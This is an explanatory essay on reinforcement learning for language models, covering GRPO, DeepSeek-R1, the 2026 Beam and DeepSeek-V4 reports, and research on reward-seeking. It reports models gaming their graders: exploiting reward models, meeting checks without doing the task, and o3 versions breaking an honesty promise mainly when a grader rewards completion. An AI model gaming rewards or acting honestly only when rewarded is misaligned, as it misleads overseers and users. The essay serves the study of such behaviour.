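Δw = α × average of A_i ∇ ln π(y_i|x)

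where A_i is the advantage of answer y_i. This is Williams's rule for sequences, with the group average as baseline and an extra division by the standard deviation. DeepSeek's researchers presented GRPO as a variant of PPO without the critic, so the descent from REINFORCE is documented at every step. Dropping the critic saves a network that is often as large as the policy.

Williams's proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the action just taken, and this one does, because each answer's reward is part of the average. With four answers, each supplies a quarter of its own baseline, which only shrinks the average update to three quarters of the true gradient, without changing its direction. The baseline can also leave out each answer's own reward. It is then 1/3 for the two correct answers and 2/3 for the two wrong ones, and the differences are +0.67 and −0.67. In their 2024 paper *Back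 to Basics*, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at the company Cohere recommended this version for learning from human preferences. They argued that PPO's precautions are mostly unnecessary for a language model, because training starts from a good policy.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the model solves a question half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the update. If it solves the question once in a hundred attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the division multiplies the update by about ten. Questions the model almost never or almost always solves therefore get extra weight, so in 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division.

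If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. So developers look for questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto similarly advised in 1985 starting the pole balancer on an easier version of its task.

GRPO also shares the crude credit assignment that made Williams's method for sequences slow. Developers now compensate by training on very large numbers of attempts. The American company Reflection AI trained its first open model, Beam, on more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

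### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used checkable rewards to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text. Its researchers used GRPO without first showing the model any worked examples. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The researchers decided against a learned reward model for this stage because they expected the policy to exploit its errors.

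They tested the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Its score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% when they took the most common of its 64 answers to each question. Its chains of reasoning grew much longer during training, and it began to go back and check its own work. The program rewarded correct results rather than either habit directly, but longer reasoning led to more correct results.

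R1-Zero was unpleasant to read, since it mixed languages and laid out its reasoning badly. A checking program that looks only at the final number has no reason to penalise this. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore went through more stages:

1. It imitated a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It trained on checkable tasks by GRPO, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
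3. It imitated about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning that had led to good answers and the rest covered tasks such as writing.
4. It trained by GRPO again, with checkable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination, so the additional stages didn't cost it its skill in mathematics.

The last stage is a small version of RLHF. According to a longer account published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which answer in each pair was better. The researchers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit the reward model. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured in 2022. A program that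 compares two whole numbers is much harder to exploit, so the training on mathematics could go on for longer.

### Where preferences remain

Two technical reports from 2026 show which stages of training still depend on human preferences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the successor to the models above, and the Beam report comes from a competitor.

| Stage | DeepSeek-V4 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | GRPO, mostly with rules and tests | GRPO, mostly with rules and tests |
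| Open-ended requests | GRPO, scored by a language model that follows a written rubric | GRPO, scored by a language model that compares the answer with a fixed alternative |
| Role of human judgments | "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" | new ratings and comparisons every two weeks |
| Merging the specialists | imitation of more than ten teacher models | imitation of two teacher models |

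Both companies train separate specialists and then distil them into one model. This student model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its probabilities at each token towards those of the teacher best suited to the task. Beam's merging stage uses no reward. Human preferences influence the finished model indirectly, through a teacher trained to satisfy them.

Classic reward models output only a number, but DeepSeek and Reflection use generative reward models, which are language models that reason about an answer before grading it. DeepSeek uses the policy itself for this and trains its judging along with its writing. *DeepSeek-V4* credits this arrangement with very robust scores. However, the policy may well miss the same errors when judging answers as when writing them, and the few human annotations are the main protection against this.

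Reflection relies more on people. Every two weeks, annotators compared answers from the latest version of Beam and from comparable models on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair, and the label was the average of the three judgements that agreed most. Annotators also rated the answers on nine qualities, such as correctness, focus and tone. One factor accounted for most of the variation in these ratings and had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. It was therefore reasonable to summarise each answer with a single score, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

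When people judged early, weak versions of Beam, they gave the most weight to coverage of the question. Focus mattered more later. The annotators' preferences may have stayed the same, since weak answers probably leave things out and strong ones ramble, so different qualities decide the comparison. Either way, a reward model fitted to the first batch would have kept rewarding coverage after people gave it less weight.

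The training also had familiar problems. Under Reflection's first recipe, the quality of Beam's answers peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Reflection then switched to stronger judges and compared the answers with harder alternatives, and later added penalties for particular tricks. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, as the one for summaries had in 2020, so the engineers subtracted a penalty for length. Beam had also learned to ask for missing information in exercises with simulated users, and it started asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. Adding two graders, weighted by how well they agreed with human labels, reduced this.

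Human raters preferred answers from Beam, trained with the final recipe, to those of GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.3% of comparisons. An automatic judge calibrated on the human labels predicted 56.5%. This agreement is better evidence for the recipe than a rising reward during training, because the policy never trained on the raters' judgments of these answers.

### Checks that need a judge

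Many tasks are harder to check than arithmetic but easier to check than conversation. One of Reflection's exercises required Beam to follow explicit instructions, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, which a short program can verify. When the program was the only source of reward, the model met the limit without doing what the user had asked. Reflection therefore gave a reward of 1 only if the answer passed the program's check and a language model also judged that it addressed the user's request.

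Another exercise rewarded Beam for admitting ignorance. On short factual questions, a correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer 0.5. A model that is right with probability p receives an average reward of p for answering, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5. Before this training, when Beam reasoned for longer about questions it had declined after brief reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly. Afterwards it answered 12% wrongly. The training changed when Beam answered without teaching it new facts. Reflection set the threshold by choosing a reward of 0.5 for declining, and a reward of 0.8 would have produced a much more cautious model.

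An earlier version of this reward had five levels and was higher for confident correct answers than for hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit that.

For tasks such as medical advice, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how well this works when the judge is weak. The training reward kept rising while scores from a panel of reference judges levelled off, and the policy increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. A rubric makes the judgment more explicit, but the policy still learns to satisfy the rubric as that particular judge applies it.

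### Models that side with their grader

Over-optimisation can happen even if the policy has no representation of a grader, because the policy need only drift towards whatever scores well. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and aims for that. Such a model is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, it behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers intend.

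*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is acting on its beliefs about the grader or on a preference of its own. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code the way they were told the grader prefers, the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader.

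The documents must describe two parties with conflicting tastes, because in early trials that described only one party's taste, the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

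They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the later versions favoured the grader more in conflicts with users and with OpenAI's leadership. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

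The clearest result comes from a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor that it would be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and with about 300 attempts in each condition, chance can't explain it. Despite the 87%, the documents about completing the task didn't make the late version less honest, because it broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader valued honesty. It is encouraging that the model could be honest, but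 worrying that it was honest mainly when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning one way of gaming a reward seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

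*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, before and after its training on checkable rewards, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with a different training history, so both results could be right. It suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

### Why a habit spreads

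The Beam report contains a simple theory of how reinforcement learning changes a model's habits, borrowed from population genetics. Suppose that a fraction p of the model's answers show a certain habit, and that these answers earn rewards g standard deviations higher than the others in their group. The log-odds L of the habit, ln[p/(1 − p)], then change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g p(1 − p)

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A habit that raises the reward spreads, one that lowers it dies out, and one that makes no difference stays as common as it was after imitation. A habit present in half of all answers gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one present in 1%, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second. A habit that the model never shows can't spread at all. This is why Reflection had to teach Beam by example to decline questions before it could reward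 declining.

Reflection's engineers measured p and g at the start of training and fitted the constant on one run. With these values, the equation predicted whether particular unwanted behaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions. A companion formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results across 318 runs. Thorndike's law of effect described the same general relationship without giving rates.

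*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training set-ups. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

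If a model trains on a single kind of puzzle, a trick for that puzzle may be rewarded as often as working out what the grader will reward. If the same training is spread over a hundred kinds of puzzle, each trick gets a hundredth of the practice, while working out what the grader will reward is still reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it is very rare at the start. Developers normally rely on variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, so this would be an awkward trade-off. There is still little evidence that this happens in large models. The o3 study followed one run over time and didn't vary how diverse the training was.

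### The founders' view

Sutton doubts that training of this kind leads to the intelligence he and Barto set out to study. In their interview with Communications of the ACM, he described two ways of making a mind, one in which people are deeply involved and the system learns from human data, and another in which it learns from experience. He put language models "clearly on the side of learning from humans". He said they imitate people, have no goals of their own, and can tell true from false only by what people have told them. He also objects that deep learning systems learn once and are then frozen, because he thinks learning should be continual.

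Yet Sutton also said that one can see reinforcement learning as a collection of tools, which language models use both in RLHF and in what he thinks people wrongly call reasoning. Barto takes a similar view of much of the field's recent work. RLHF meets the two requirements for reinforcement learning that Sutton gave in the same interview. It is associative, because the model learns which answers suit which prompts, and evaluative, because the reward grades an answer without supplying a better one. DPO is a doubtful case, because a model trained on fixed comparisons gets evaluations but does not try out answers of its own.

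The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the evaluation comes from. In an April 2025 essay, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, objected to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. They argued that a system trained this way can't discover a good idea that its raters fail to appreciate. TD-Gammon gives their argument some support, because it helped to persuade backgammon experts to abandon an opening they had played for thirty years. Some builders of language models share the worry. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that RLHF is "just barely" reinforcement learning, because a reward model is a poor substitute for winning a game.

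Others who build such systems are content to use reinforcement learning as a tool. *Three seasons of RL*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes this acceptance as central to the field's turn towards language models. It also expresses doubt that agents acting in the physical world could generalise well without collecting their own data, so it does not rule out the larger ambition.

Checkable rewards have made the builders' case stronger. R1-Zero learned mathematics from its own attempts, without being shown how to reason during that training. It improved because some attempts worked and others didn't, which is what Sutton means by learning from experience. But it began as a model of human text, and people had written the problems and the answers. Without training on human text, its early attempts would have been random strings of tokens, and almost none would have earned a reward.

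For conversation, builders can instead answer that human judgments are the ultimate standard, which is how Reflection treats them for Beam's conversational behaviour. On this view, a person's reaction is the result itself, whereas an expert's opinion of a backgammon move only stands in for the result. Silver and Sutton do accept some human feedback, such as a report that a cake tasted good from someone who has eaten it, but Beam's annotators did something closer to judging the recipe.
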